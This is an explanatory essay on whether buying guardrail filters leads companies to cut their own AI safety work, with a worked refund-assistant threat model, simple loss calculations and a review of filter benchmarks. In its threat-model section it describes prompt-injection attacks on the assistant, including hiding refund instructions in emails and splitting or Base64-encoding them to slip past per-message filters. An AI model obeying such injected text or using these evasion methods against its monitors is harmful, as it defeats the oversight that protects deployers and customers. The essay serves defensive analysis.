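# Does adopting vendor guardrail products displace in-house AI safety effort?

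## What guardrail products do and what displacement would mean

A guardrail product is a purchased or hosted service that screens the inputs, outputs or attempted actions of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and blocks, edits or flags anything that breaks a rule. The usual buyer is a deployer, a company that uses a model it did not train. Deployers also do their own safety work. They decide which databases an assistant may open, test it before launch, monitor it afterwards and investigate when something goes wrong. If buying a guardrail product causes a company to do less of this work, the purchase has displaced in-house effort, and the company may end up no safer than before.

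People use the word "guardrail" for much more than filters. *What are AI guardrails?*, an IBM explainer (Krantz and Jonker, 2025), includes cleaned training data, encryption and access controls, with corporate governance as a "zeroth" guardrail. Under that definition, we couldn't ask whether guardrails displace access controls, because access controls are guardrails. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, a paper from the vendor Enkrypt AI (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025), uses a narrower definition that suits the question better. A guardrail G is a separate layer that takes the model's answer y to a prompt x and gives the user y′ = G(y) instead. Commercial products also screen x. Because the layer is separate, a company can add it without changing the model or the rest of the application, but it works only on the material that someone routes through it.

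### One request, from email to refund

A retailer's assistant might read customers' emails, look up orders in a database, write replies and issue refunds through a payment tool. A customer might write that a lamp arrived broken, ask for a refund and, to be helpful, paste in a full card number.

The application sends the email to the guardrail before the model receives it. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, Amazon's service checks the text against every policy the deployer has configured, in parallel to save time. If a policy is triggered, the service returns a message that the deployer wrote in advance and discards the model's work. Otherwise the model answers, and the service checks the answer against the output policies. The customer then receives the answer unchanged, the answer with sensitive details masked, or a stock message instead.

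Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* uses almost the same example. A customer types a card number into a service chatbot, and Model Armor, Google's hosted filter, blocks the message and advises against sharing financial details. The retailer might prefer to mask the number so that the complaint about the lamp still gets through. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists blocking, masking and a third option, "detect", which records a finding without acting on it. Google Cloud has an equivalent called "inspect only" and sensibly recommends starting with it, so that the deployer can study the logs before blocking real customers. But a company that never moves past this stage has a working guardrail that blocks nothing, and an inventory that records only whether a company has a guardrail would not reveal this.

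The deployer also sets the confidence threshold at which the filter acts. A more sensitive setting catches more harmful text but flags more harmless text.

An assistant that can act needs checks in more places. Microsoft offers them at four points: the user's input, the tool call the assistant proposes, the tool's response, and the final output. The two tool checks are still in preview, and they do nothing unless the deployer configures them. If the retailer's assistant fetches mail from an inbox through a tool, the customer's email arrives as a tool response, and a guardrail set up only for user input and final output will never scan it. In Microsoft's system, a guardrail attached to an agent (a model that can take actions through tools) also overrides the one attached to the underlying model, so strict settings on the model don't protect an agent whose own settings are lax.

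### Kinds of product

Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, a directory page updated in November 2026, lists 17 such filters. Twelve are commercial or cloud services, and five have an open-source edition. The filters differ considerably in how much work they leave to the buyer.

Cloud companies sell hosted filters, such as Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, Google's Model Armor and the guardrails in Microsoft Foundry, alongside the models they host. The deployer picks categories and thresholds, and the vendor maintains the detection models. AWS updates its detection models automatically and recommends that customers keep testing.

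Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is also hosted, but it monitors traffic over time, while most filters judge one message. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that an attacker can spread an operation over many requests, each of which looks harmless alone. The service entered public beta in November 2026, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports that the company designed it with more than 100 customers. The customer stores its prompts and responses in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems, or the cloud provider's in some deployments, search that record for patterns of serious misuse, such as attempts at cyberattacks or signs of stolen credentials. Flagged cases go to the customer's security team, and no Anthropic employee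 reviews them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* tells customers that "the alert queue is now yours to staff." The service costs nothing beyond cloud storage fees, so staff time may well be the larger expense. For the retailer, it might expose a thief using the company's access key, but it would probably not flag an ordinary refund paid to the wrong person.

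Security firms sell filters too, often as an extension of products that stop employees from leaking data. Agent Security Index records that Lakera Guard, one of the better-known filters, is now Check Point AI Guardrails. *Anthropic built an inspection layer that lets enterprises block sensitive data* (Constantin, 2026) lists Netskope, Palo Alto Networks, Proofpoint and Zscaler as firms whose systems can plug into Claude through a feature called inference hooks. According to Anthropic's *Inference hooks*, Claude's servers send the conversation to the customer's security server and wait, five seconds by default, for a verdict of allow or deny. The hook covers prompts, tool results and, if the customer switches the option on, tool calls. It does not cover the final response or applications that a company builds on Anthropic's programming interface. The retailer could therefore buy one of these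 products, protect its office staff's use of Claude, and leave the customer-facing assistant unchanged.

Open-weight classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, are models that anyone can download and run as a filter. A traditional classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe, without ever receiving the policy behind the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that instead takes a written policy from the developer along with the text to judge. The retailer could write its own definition of an abusive refund demand and revise it the same afternoon. Someone still has to write the policy, however, and OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still perform better.

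Rule toolkits such as NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI leave the most work to the developer, since they supply the software for applying rules but not the rules themselves. DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who work on a competing system at IBM, note in *OneShield* that NeMo's predefined rules need continual updating, a point that hardly depends on their affiliation.

Adopting a guardrail can therefore mean ticking a box in a cloud console or having a team spend weeks writing policies and rules. A survey that counts both as adoption will mix companies whose in-house work barely changed with companies that had to do in-house work to adopt the product. Bundling makes adoption even harder to separate from in-house work. Microsoft, for example, sells its content filters in a package with red teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses.

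### A short threat model for the refund assistant

Threat modelling means listing what could go wrong in a particular system, who or what could cause it, and which control addresses each case. A practical first step is to list everything the assistant can read, use or write, which here means the inbox, the order database, the payment tool and the outgoing reply.

| What could go wrong | Cause | Does it appear in the text a filter checks? | Control that answers it |
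|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant repeats a customer's slurs or threats | An angry customer | Yes | Content filter |
| A card number ends up in logs or replies | A customer pastes it in | Yes, as a recognisable pattern | Masking |
| A hidden instruction in an email triggers a refund on someone else's order | A fraudster | Sometimes | Injection filter, and limits on the payment tool |
| The assistant refunds $5,000 on a $50 order | The payment tool accepts any amount | No; the email and the reply can both read normally | Permission rule on the tool |
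| A reply promises refunds for 60 days when the shop allows 30 | The model guesses, or the policy file is old | Only by comparison with the correct policy | Testing, and a check against a current policy file |
| A reply contains another customer's address | The database lookup matches surnames instead of accounts | In part; a filter can find an address but cannot tell whose it is | A corrected lookup, restricted to the sender's own records |

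The hidden instruction is a prompt injection, which is text placed in a model's input that makes it follow someone else's instructions. Filters catch some prompt injections. But Google Cloud says Model Armor inspects each message without the conversation history and does not decode text in encodings such as Base64. A fraudster could try splitting the instruction over three emails, or encoding it.

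Guardrail products can also catch some wrong answers about refund policy. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a grounding check, which compares an answer with a source document, and another check that tests answers against logical rules. Both depend on the retailer to supply the right document or rules. If the document still contains last year's policy, an answer that matches that policy will pass the grounding check. Microsoft's groundedness control has no effect on agents, even when a deployer adds it to the agent's guardrail.

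The $5,000 refund calls for a control on the action itself. Amazon sells one, called Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which it made generally available in March 2026. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a refund tool that only a user named John may use, and only for refunds up to $500. The system blocks any action that no rule permits, and it evaluates the proposed payment regardless of how innocent the accompanying email looks. A company can therefore buy software that enforces permissions as well as software that screens text, but it must still determine who should be allowed to process refunds and what the limit should be.

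Even the published example has two problems. The stated requirement is "$500 or less", but the rule permits only amounts below $500, so a refund of exactly $500 would fail. The rule also checks each payment separately and does not limit the number of payments, so a hundred refunds of $499 would all go through. A colleague reviewing permissions for half an hour would probably find both problems.

Vendors have begun to automate some of this thinking. In Microsoft's guided set-up, the deployer answers questions about what the agent does, such as whether it writes or executes code, and receives recommendations for suitable controls. Such a questionnaire is a reasonable start for a team that would otherwise do nothing, but it cannot reveal that the order database matches on surnames.

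### Measuring in-house effort

In-house safety effort is the threat modelling, testing, permission setting, monitoring and incident response that the deploying company does itself. To find out whether buying a guardrail product reduced this effort, someone has to measure it before and after the purchase. Most companies can use four measures.

- **Staff hours** per month on these tasks, for each AI system in use.
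- **Tests run** before each release, with a separate count of those written for this particular system. For the retailer, a test might be an email that asks for a refund on a stranger's order.
- **Permissions reviewed**, as the share of tools and data sources whose access settings a named person checked in the last quarter.
- **Incidents investigated**, as the share of alerts and complaints that someone traced to a cause.

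Crude versions of these measures mislead. A raw count of investigations will drop if the filter prevents incidents, which is a good outcome, but the share of incidents investigated should hold steady. Total hours can stay flat while the company goes from one assistant to ten, so hours are counted per system. Hours spent configuring and tuning the guardrail are in-house work, but they should be counted separately. Otherwise almost any purchase will appear to increase effort, because the product needs an administrator.

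None of the four captures quality. An engineer who understands the payment system may find more problems in a day than a contractor with a checklist finds in a month.

A fall in these figures after a purchase counts as displacement only if the purchase caused it. The retailer may have been cutting its security budget anyway. Displacement can also be harmless. If an engineer used to maintain a home-made detector for card numbers and the hosted filter does the job better, nobody is worse off when those hours disappear. Displacement is damaging when it reduces the hours spent on work in the lower half of the table, where the filter offers little.

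### Two questions that people often merge

One question is whether the product lowers risk if all else stays the same. The other is whether all else stays the same. Write R(g, e) for the company's risk, where g is 1 if it has the guardrail and 0 if it does not, and e is its in-house effort. Effort is e₀ without the purchase and e₁ with it. The full effect of buying is then

R(1, e₁) − R(0, e₀) = [R(1, e₀) − R(0, e₀)] + [R(1, e₁) − R(1, e₀)].

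The first bracket is the effect of the filter with effort held constant. The second is the effect of any change in effort that the purchase causes, and it is zero if effort does not change.

Some invented figures show how a filter can work as advertised and still leave the retailer worse off. Suppose abuse, leaked card numbers and injected instructions cost the retailer $40,000 a year, while bad permissions, wrong answers and the faulty database lookup cost $60,000. A filter that removes 70% of the first group saves $28,000 and lowers the total from $100,000 to $72,000. But suppose the filter also reassures the team enough that they stop reviewing permissions, and losses in the second group rise to $100,000. The total is then $112,000, which is $12,000 a year more than before the retailer bought the filter. A test of the filter alone could not detect the increase in the second group.

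In-house effort could respond to a purchase in several ways. It could fall, which some vendors more or less offer as a benefit: AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* promotes its permission rules as "eliminating the need for custom security implementation." It could stay the same, in which case the purchase affects safety only through the product itself. It could also rise, if the product complements in-house work by producing alerts that someone must read or logs that reveal problems nobody knew about. Google Cloud advises customers to test the filter on representative messages, monitor it in production and collect reports of wrongly blocked content, which would increase in-house effort if they followed the advice.

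Effort could also move to other risks while the total stays the same. The retailer's engineer, who no longer has to maintain card-number patterns, might work on the payment tool's limits, and the company would benefit from both the product and the extra work. Or the engineer might adjust the harassment threshold because customers complain about blocked emails, while nobody looks at the database lookup. Staff hours would be identical in both cases, so a researcher would need a record of which risks the hours went to in order to tell them apart.

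## Why a purchase might weaken or strengthen in-house work

The worry that protection makes people careless predates language models, and it has been debated longest in relation to cars. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman compared US road deaths before and after regulators required seat belts, padded instrument panels and other safety equipment in new cars. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) reports that he found no fall in the highway death rate, a shift in deaths from drivers towards pedestrians, and an increase in crashes that damaged only property. He attributed this to people driving harder in safer cars. This is called risk compensation, which the injury researcher James Hedlund, in a 2000 lecture reviewing the debate, described as the theory that we "use up" the extra safety through riskier actions.

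For the retailer with the refund assistant, the equivalent of driving harder might be skipping a permission review or letting the assistant pay out larger sums. A purchase could also reduce in-house work without making anyone feel safer, because it costs money, and in some companies it could increase that work. These mechanisms affect different kinds of work, so it helps to separate filterable risks, which show up in the text that a filter checks (slurs, pasted card numbers), from unfilterable ones, which don't (a payment tool that accepts any amount).

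### Risk compensation

Peltzman's driver is rational and weighs the time saved by driving faster against the higher chance of dying. With a safety device, driving faster adds less risk than before, so drivers will generally want to go faster. How much faster depends on the driver. In *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) explain that a driver may take the whole benefit as safety, take it all as speed, split it between the two, or even end up less safe than before. They conclude that we can't predict from theory whether safety will improve, so we have to measure it.

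Gerald Wilde's *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982) makes a much stronger claim, that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk a population is willing to accept. People compare the risk they feel with this target and adjust their behaviour until the two match, much as a thermostat regulates temperature, so a device that leaves the target unchanged brings no lasting gain. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) explains that the target depends on what people think they gain and lose by behaving safely. Installing a filter would not change a company's target, though a large customer threatening to leave after a data leak might.

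Vrolix gives the standard example in Wilde's favour. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, deaths and injuries dropped sharply, presumably because everyone was nervous, and returned to their old level within about a year. But Wilde doesn't explain how to measure the target, so if accidents fall and stay down, a defender of the theory can always reply that the target must have fallen too.

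Most of the road evidence suggests that compensation is real but partial. Vrolix reports that Harvey and Durbin studied Britain's 1983 seat-belt law and estimated a 23% fall in casualties among car drivers, alongside rises in deaths of 7.8% for pedestrians and 13.4% for cyclists. They warned that other factors might explain the rises. In the United States, Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation but concluded that the engineering benefits of safety devices "appear to swamp" it. Research on mask-wearing in the pandemic had a similar result. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (2023) found that people stand nearer to someone in a mask, but that compensation is "at best partial".

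Racing drivers, whose job is to turn any spare safety margin into speed, seem by contrast to have fully offset safety improvements. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One, estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

Winston and colleagues also report no benefit, but their evidence is limited. They matched 1,307 drivers in Washington State to accident records for 1992 to 1996 and found that airbags and antilock brakes had no statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. They took this to mean that drivers had traded the added safety for quicker trips. However, they had no data on speed, and their original sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse. With so few serious accidents, the study could have missed a substantial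 benefit.

In the Chicago Booth Review interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman calls the 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" that an undergraduate would have to redo. Peltzman also says that critics accept the basic theory and argue about the size of the response in particular cases. That seems a fair summary of fifty years of research. The research makes displacement by guardrail products plausible, but it gives no estimate of how large it would be, because a company, unlike a driver, divides the decisions and the consequences among different people. One person buys the filter, another sets the permissions, and a customer may suffer the loss.

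### When people compensate

The conditions under which people compensate apply to companies better than the percentages for how much they compensate. Hedlund proposed four conditions, which Vrolix summarises. If any of them is not met, that is a reason to expect no compensation.

- **Visibility.** People don't compensate for protection they haven't noticed. If the cloud team switches on a hosted filter and tells nobody, the engineer who sets the payment tool's limits has no reason to relax.
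- **Effect.** The measure has to change how the work feels or how risky it seems. A dashboard that reports 300 blocked attacks a week would probably do this.
- **Motivation.** People need something to gain from changing. Engineers with a launch date usually have plenty to gain from skipping a permission review, which is slow and wins little praise.
- **Control.** They also need the freedom to change. If the release procedure won't let an assistant go live until a named person has signed off its permissions, a filter can't quietly remove that step.

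The last condition is the easiest for a company to arrange itself. It also suggests that displacement should be more common in a young company with informal habits than in a bank with a fixed release checklist, although the bank's checklist could be a poor one.

Vrolix also reports six factors from the transport researcher Rune Elvik. One is that people compensate more for measures that prevent accidents than for measures that soften them, because drivers get immediate feedback from better brakes but none from an airbag until they crash. By that reasoning, a filter is like better brakes, because the team can watch it block things, and a $500 cap on refunds is like an airbag. But the Formula One study found the opposite pattern. Its drivers responded more strongly when the analysis considered only the chance of dying once an accident had happened, so a spending cap might also lead a team to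 relax. Another of Elvik's factors is the size of the engineering improvement, which implies that the better a filter works, the more in-house effort it may displace.

### Relaxing about the wrong risks

None of this yet explains why a company would neglect risks that guardrails can't filter. A rational driver with better brakes follows the car in front more closely but has no reason to stop checking the tyres. Similarly, a rational retailer might retire its home-made card-number detector but would keep reviewing the payment tool. The purchase would reduce work on the payment tool only if somebody made a mistake or the two kinds of work shared people or money.

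There is some laboratory evidence that people make this mistake. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016), adults wore an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. The helmet group scored higher on measures of risk taking, although the tasks involved no danger that a helmet could reduce and the researchers had presented the helmet only as a mount for the tracker. They suggest that the helmet unconsciously reminded people of safety. I would not base a company policy on a brief experiment with individuals, but it does show that people can act as if equipment protects them from risks it does not reduce.

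A mistake of this kind can leave people worse off than without the protection. Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz (2010), in *Beneficial safety decreases*, model a person who chooses how much risk to take for some reward. A safer environment offers more reward for the same risk. The person judges very small and very large risks correctly but underestimates the ones in between. If the safer environment leads the person into that middle range, they take on more risk than they intended, and the loss can exceed the benefit of the extra safety. One of their examples is the child-proof medicine cap, which the United States introduced in 1972. The economist W. Kip Viscusi attributed 3,500 additional poisonings of young children a year to it. The likely reason, mentioned by Winston and colleagues, is that people leave hard-to-open caps off.

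The retailer could make the same error with a detection rate. Suppose the team believes its filter stops 95% of injected instructions and therefore gives the assistant wider access. If the true figure on its own email is 70%, 30 of every 100 attempts get through instead of the expected 5, and the wider access lets each one do more harm.

The closest argument about AI systems, in Bhatia and Neuman's *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026), concerns automatic undo. The paper considers agents that ask for confirmation when they are unsure whether an action matches what the user wanted. Frequent questions annoy users, so if the system can easily reverse a mistaken action, developers may be tempted to let the agent guess more often and ask less. The developer then gets a smoother product while others bear the harm from its failures, which economists call moral hazard. Bhatia and Neuman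 present this as a hypothesis and have not measured it. Their proposed remedy, which would also suit filters, is to keep a permanent record of every reversal against the agent that caused it, so that a harmless failure still counts as a warning.

### A fixed budget

A purchase can displace in-house work even when everyone involved understands the filter's limits. If the retailer's security budget is fixed for the year and the filter takes a quarter of it, only three quarters is left for everything else. The filter can also take up staff time, since the person who adjusts its thresholds and reads its alerts may be the one who used to review permissions.

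The argument that buying a vendor's filter takes resources from in-house safety work holds only if both draw on the same budget or staff time. It fails if the board approves extra money for the filter. If the filter replaces something more expensive, the purchase could strengthen in-house work by freeing money for it.

A company that cuts its budget after buying a filter may drop work that the filter doesn't replace, not just the work it makes redundant. A permission review, for example, is easier to drop than the software licence because it has no contract or renewal date.

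A free filter could also lead to cuts, for a reason that Vrolix takes from the researcher Brian Dulisse. Suppose a person divides limited resources between safety and other goods, and a new device raises their safety from S₁ to S₂ at no cost. They now have more safety than they would have chosen to pay for, so they trade some of it for other things and settle at S₃, usually between S₁ and S₂. A company might do this by moving a security engineer to product work. It would still be safer than before if it had judged S₂ correctly.

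### Symbolic adoption

Risk compensation assumes that the company bought the filter to be safer. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt practices to gain legitimacy, and keep them separate from daily work to avoid disrupting it. Angst, Block and colleagues apply this idea to security in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter* (2017), using the example of a house with an alarm sticker in the window but no alarm. Customers and regulators, like burglars, can see signs of protection much more easily than they can see whether a working system is behind them.

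A study of US hospitals tested the prediction that organisations with few resources and little scrutiny adopt a practice symbolically, while those watched by inspectors and journalists adopt it substantively, with staff building it into their routines. If the same holds for guardrail products, a small deployer whose customers ask only whether it has a filter will buy one and leave it on the setting that records problems without blocking them.

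Symbolic adoption can displace in-house work only if the company was already doing some, and doing it partly for show. Suppose the retailer tests its assistant before each release mainly because a large business customer demands evidence of safety. If that customer will accept a guardrail certificate instead, the retailer can meet the demand more cheaply and drop the tests. The filter would then have displaced work even though nobody felt safer or ran short of money. Whether this happens depends on what the customer, insurer or regulator will accept as evidence.

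### How a purchase could strengthen in-house work

The arguments on the other side rest on reasoning more than measurement, but they are reasonable.

Specialists should do routine filtering better than most deployers could. A vendor that screens traffic for thousands of companies sees a new attack phrase early and can update every customer at once, while the retailer might first see it when it succeeds. This helps against attacks that look alike everywhere, but not against harms that depend on the retailer's own systems, since no other customer's traffic will reveal that the retailer's database matches on surnames.

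Good routine filtering could free staff, such as the engineer who maintained the card-number detector, for work only they can do. This will happen only if the filter saves more time than it takes to run, the company keeps the engineer on safety work, and someone chooses the right problem. The filter may not save time overall. If it wrongly blocks 1% of 20,000 emails a day, it creates 200 complaints or manual checks daily, which take nearly seven hours at two minutes each.

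Filter logs may be the most useful of the three, because they show a company what people are attempting. Many teams have never seen a prompt injection aimed at their own product. If an engineer finds forty emails in the retailer's log with hidden instructions to issue refunds, they will ask what would have happened if one had got through, and may put a limit on the payment tool. The logs only help if someone reads them, and they contain only what the filter detected. A team that plans its work from them alone will keep improving its defences against the kinds of risk a filter can catch.

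### The mechanisms in numbers

A simple model with invented figures shows how much in-house work a company can lose before a filter stops being worth having. Without any protection, the company expects losses of 100 a year, 60 from filterable risks and 40 from unfilterable ones. In-house work halves both, leaving 30 + 20 = 50. The company then buys a filter that stops 70% of the remaining filterable losses.

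If in-house work continues as before, the filter reduces the filterable part from 30 to 9, and the total is 29. If in-house work stops completely, the filter reduces the original 60 to 18, the other 40 is unchanged, and the total is 58. The company is then worse off than it was with in-house work and no filter, when the total was 50.

In general, let v be the filterable share of the risk, d the share of filterable losses that the filter stops, and h the share of all losses that in-house work removes. Then

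loss = 100 × (1 − h) × (1 − dv).

With d = 0.7 and v = 0.6, the last factor is 0.58, so the purchase breaks even when 58 × (1 − h) = 50, or h ≈ 0.14. In-house work can therefore decline from removing 50% of losses to removing about 14% before buying the filter leaves the company worse off.

If most of the risk is unfilterable, h has very little room to fall. When 20% of the risk is filterable and 80% is not, the last factor is 0.86 and the break-even value of h is about 42%. Losing one experienced engineer could lower h from 50% to 42%.

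| | 60 filterable, 40 not | 20 filterable, 80 not |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100 | 100 |
| Filter only | 58 | 86 |
| In-house work only | 50 | 50 |
| Both | 29 | 43 |
| In-house reduction at which the filter's benefit is gone | about 14% | about 42% |
| Growth in use at which the filter's benefit is gone | about 72% | about 16% |

A company with no in-house work has nothing to displace, so it gains from the filter whether the figure falls from 100 to 58 or to 86. A small firm in that position should probably buy the filter and not worry about the Peltzman effect.

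The last row covers a company that keeps up its in-house work but uses the assistant more because it now seems safe. This is the nearest equivalent to driving faster. If losses grow in proportion to use, 72% more conversations take the total from 29 back to 50. The company may be happy with that trade because it earns money from the extra conversations, just as the driver arrives sooner. Customers whose addresses leak, like Peltzman's pedestrians, get little of the benefit.

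The same formula applies to the budget argument. Suppose in-house results are proportional to in-house spending and the filter takes a quarter of the budget. In-house work then removes 37.5% of losses instead of 50%. Total losses are about 36 in the first company, still well below 50, but about 54 in the second. Buying the filter therefore makes the second company less safe, even if no one is overconfident. The damage would be smaller if the last quarter of the in-house budget was achieving less than the rest.

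The result also depends heavily on which work the company drops. In the first company, dropping only the in-house work on filterable risks leaves 18 + 20 = 38, which is still better than 50. Dropping only the work on unfilterable risks leaves 9 + 40 = 49, which eliminates almost all of the filter's benefit. In the second company, the corresponding totals are 46 and 83.

Under the formula, each additional percentage point of filterable losses that in-house work removes saves 0.6 before the purchase but only 0.18 afterwards, because the filter would have stopped most of those losses anyway. For unfilterable losses in the first company, the saving is 0.4 both before and after. A well-informed manager therefore has a good economic reason to do less in-house filtering after buying a filter, but no such reason to reduce in-house work on unfilterable losses.

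Moving the freed staff to unfilterable risks can reduce losses overall, but how easily depends on the company's mix of filterable and unfilterable risks. If the first company gives up its own work on filterable risks, it has to remove more than 72.5% of unfilterable losses, up from 50%, to bring its total losses below 29. The second company has to remove only about 54% to bring its total below 43. The companies for which displacement is most dangerous therefore also gain most readily from redirecting their staff.

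The model may overstate the filter's benefit because it assumes the filter stops 70% of whatever in-house work misses, when the two may catch the same easy cases. If the filter would also have stopped everything that in-house work stops in the filterable group, the combined total is 38 instead of 29. The company could then drop its own work on filterable risks without changing that total, but it would have less room for neglect elsewhere.

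### What has to be measured

Theory alone can't determine whether the loss goes up or down, because each mechanism could be real but too small to matter. Peltzman's model allows every outcome from a full gain to a net loss. Wilde's model allows only one long-run outcome but depends on a quantity that nobody knows how to measure. The arguments that vendor guardrails and in-house work are complements are no more precise about how many engineers will read the logs.

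The model narrows the dispute to a few quantities a company could observe. The filterable share v is probably the hardest to measure, but a company could estimate it roughly by sorting past incidents by whether a filter could have caught them. The company has to measure the detection rate d on its own traffic. If the filter in the first company stops 30% of filterable losses instead of 70%, the break-even value of h rises from 14% to 39%, and a purchase that could have broken even despite considerable neglect of in-house work can now do so only with very little neglect. The company also has to record its in-house effort on each kind of risk, the number of conversations the assistant handles, and the range of tools it may use.

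Comparing companies that buy filters with companies that don't would not reliably show whether the purchases displace in-house work. Winston and colleagues found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to acquire airbags and antilock brakes, so a simple comparison would have credited the equipment with preventing accidents that those drivers were unlikely to have anyway. Careful companies may likewise be the first to buy guardrail products. Buyers would then show more in-house work and fewer incidents even if every purchase had displaced some effort. The opposite bias is also possible if companies tend to buy a filter just after a serious incident.

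## What tests of guardrail products measure

The filter in the invented example stopped 70% of filterable losses, and the company's position after the purchase depended heavily on that figure. Published tests of real products report detection rates from 0% to above 95%, sometimes for the same product. Much of this variation comes from the choice of test items, so a score is of little use to a buyer who doesn't know which items were tested.

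### Detection, false alarms and F1

A detection rate is the share of harmful items that a filter catches, and a false positive rate is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags. Neither rate is meaningful alone, because a filter could catch every harmful item by flagging everything, or avoid all false positives by flagging nothing.

Many papers combine the two kinds of error in a score called F1, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful). If half the test items are harmful, a filter that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of about 67 out of 100. A product that scores below 67 on such a test does worse, by this measure, than blocking every message.

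For *POLY-GUARD*, the largest test broken down by industry, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected more than 150 policy documents, including social media rules, guidance from bar associations and the EU AI Act. They had language models write examples that broke each rule, then edit each example slightly to make a harmless one on the same topic. This produced over 100,000 items in eight fields, which they used to test 19 filters.

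Amazon Bedrock Guardrails detected 80% of the violations in cybersecurity, 53% in finance, 33% in law and 27% under the EU AI Act. Its F1 score beat the baseline of 67 only in cybersecurity. Azure Content Safety, Microsoft's hosted filter, detected 11% to 13% in social media and less than 3% everywhere else. A general filter for abusive language would not be expected to recognise insider trading, so the low scores partly reflect a mismatch between product and test, but a bank could also buy a filter that doesn't match its risks. Granite Guardian, a small open-weight model from IBM, detected 86% in finance and 74% in law.

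On social media content, the 19 filters caught an average of 48% of harmful items, and an average of 70% of the items they flagged were harmful. If half the items in a set are harmful, those averages imply that about one harmless item in five is wrongly flagged. Ordinary customer emails should cause fewer false alarms, because the harmless items in this test were edited versions of harmful ones. Two of the researchers work at Virtue AI, an AI security company that helped fund the study, although none of its products was among the 19.

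Kang and colleagues also compared four generations of Meta's Llama Guard on Instagram's rules. The average F1 rose from 29 to 61, but the hate speech score fell from 78 to 73 between the third and fourth generations. An update can therefore improve the product overall while weakening the one category a deployer cares about. AWS updates Bedrock's filter automatically, so a customer who tested it last year tested a different filter from the one now in use.

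### Easy items and awkward ones

Guardrails score highest on tests that leave out the hard cases. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers. None of the three researchers works for a guardrail vendor, and the UK AI Security Institute gave the project a grant. The content test includes only plainly harmful or plainly harmless requests. The best specialised filter, Qwen3Guard, detected 95% of the harmful requests and flagged none of the 300 harmless ones.

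Results are much worse on real conversations that embarrassed a company. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten moderation systems on 68 publicly documented failures of deployed assistants and on corrected versions of the same conversations. OpenAI's moderation service detected 12% of the failures with no false positives, and Azure detected 49% with 3%. Lakera detected 56% but also flagged 46% of the corrected versions, which is close to chance. LLM Guard, an open-source toolkit, had the highest detection rate, at 76%, with 40% false positives.

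These failures included wrong facts and unauthorised promises, which a filter can't detect without the correct facts or the company's policy. The general-purpose model GPT-4o, given a written list of hazards, detected 90% with 8% false positives. But it had an advantage, because the list contained the same categories the researchers had used to label the conversations.

The set also makes filters look worse than they are, because it draws on public incidents, and a harm that a filter blocked would not have become one. The researchers work for Giskard, which sells testing tools for AI and so benefits if filters look insufficient. They advise against treating the 68 conversations as a quantitative benchmark.

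*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), a larger audit of commercial services, shows how much the wording of harmful text matters. The team, from German universities and research institutes, sent over five million queries to five services between March and August 2024. The table gives results for two of their four data sets, one of long comments with openly abusive language and the other of posts that insult a group through stereotypes and insinuation.

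| Service | Open abuse: detected | Open abuse: false positives | Implied abuse: detected | Implied abuse: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 92% | 8% | 75% | 13% |
| Google Natural Language | 98% | 58% | 78% | 50% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 74% | 17% | 47% | 9% |
| Microsoft Content Moderator | 72% | 20% | 58% | 32% |
| Perspective (Google's sister company Jigsaw) | 79% | 3% | 45% | 22% |

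Google's service has the best detection in both columns, but it would be the worst choice for most companies because it flags at least half of the harmless text.

An average false positive rate can also hide differences in whose messages get blocked. All five services relied heavily on words that name a group. In one set of 400 statements about Jewish people, half of them harmless, Google's service flagged 385. If the retailer's filter had this fault, it might be far more likely to block an email asking for delivery before Passover than one asking for delivery before the weekend.

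Some of these errors probably come from the choice of threshold. Hartmann and colleagues found that the services' confidence scores separated harmful from harmless text better than the resulting yes-or-no decisions did, and asked the vendors for better guidance on setting thresholds.

Tests disagree most about prompt injection. On two public data sets, Waibl and colleagues measured 96% detection with 14% false positives for Lakera Guard, and 92% detection with 0.3% false positives for the open-weight detector PIGuard. No general language model detected more than 69%. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested injections hidden in legal contracts and got the opposite result. Two general models, both versions of Claude, caught four times as many injections as the best specialised detectors, with fewer false positives, which means the specialised detectors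 caught at most about a quarter.

The instructions given to the general models may explain much of this. In the first test, the researchers asked the models whether the text was harmful. In the second, they asked what an embedded instruction targeted and what it would do. Contracts are also full of legitimate commands, which probably seldom appear in the chat messages used to train a detector.

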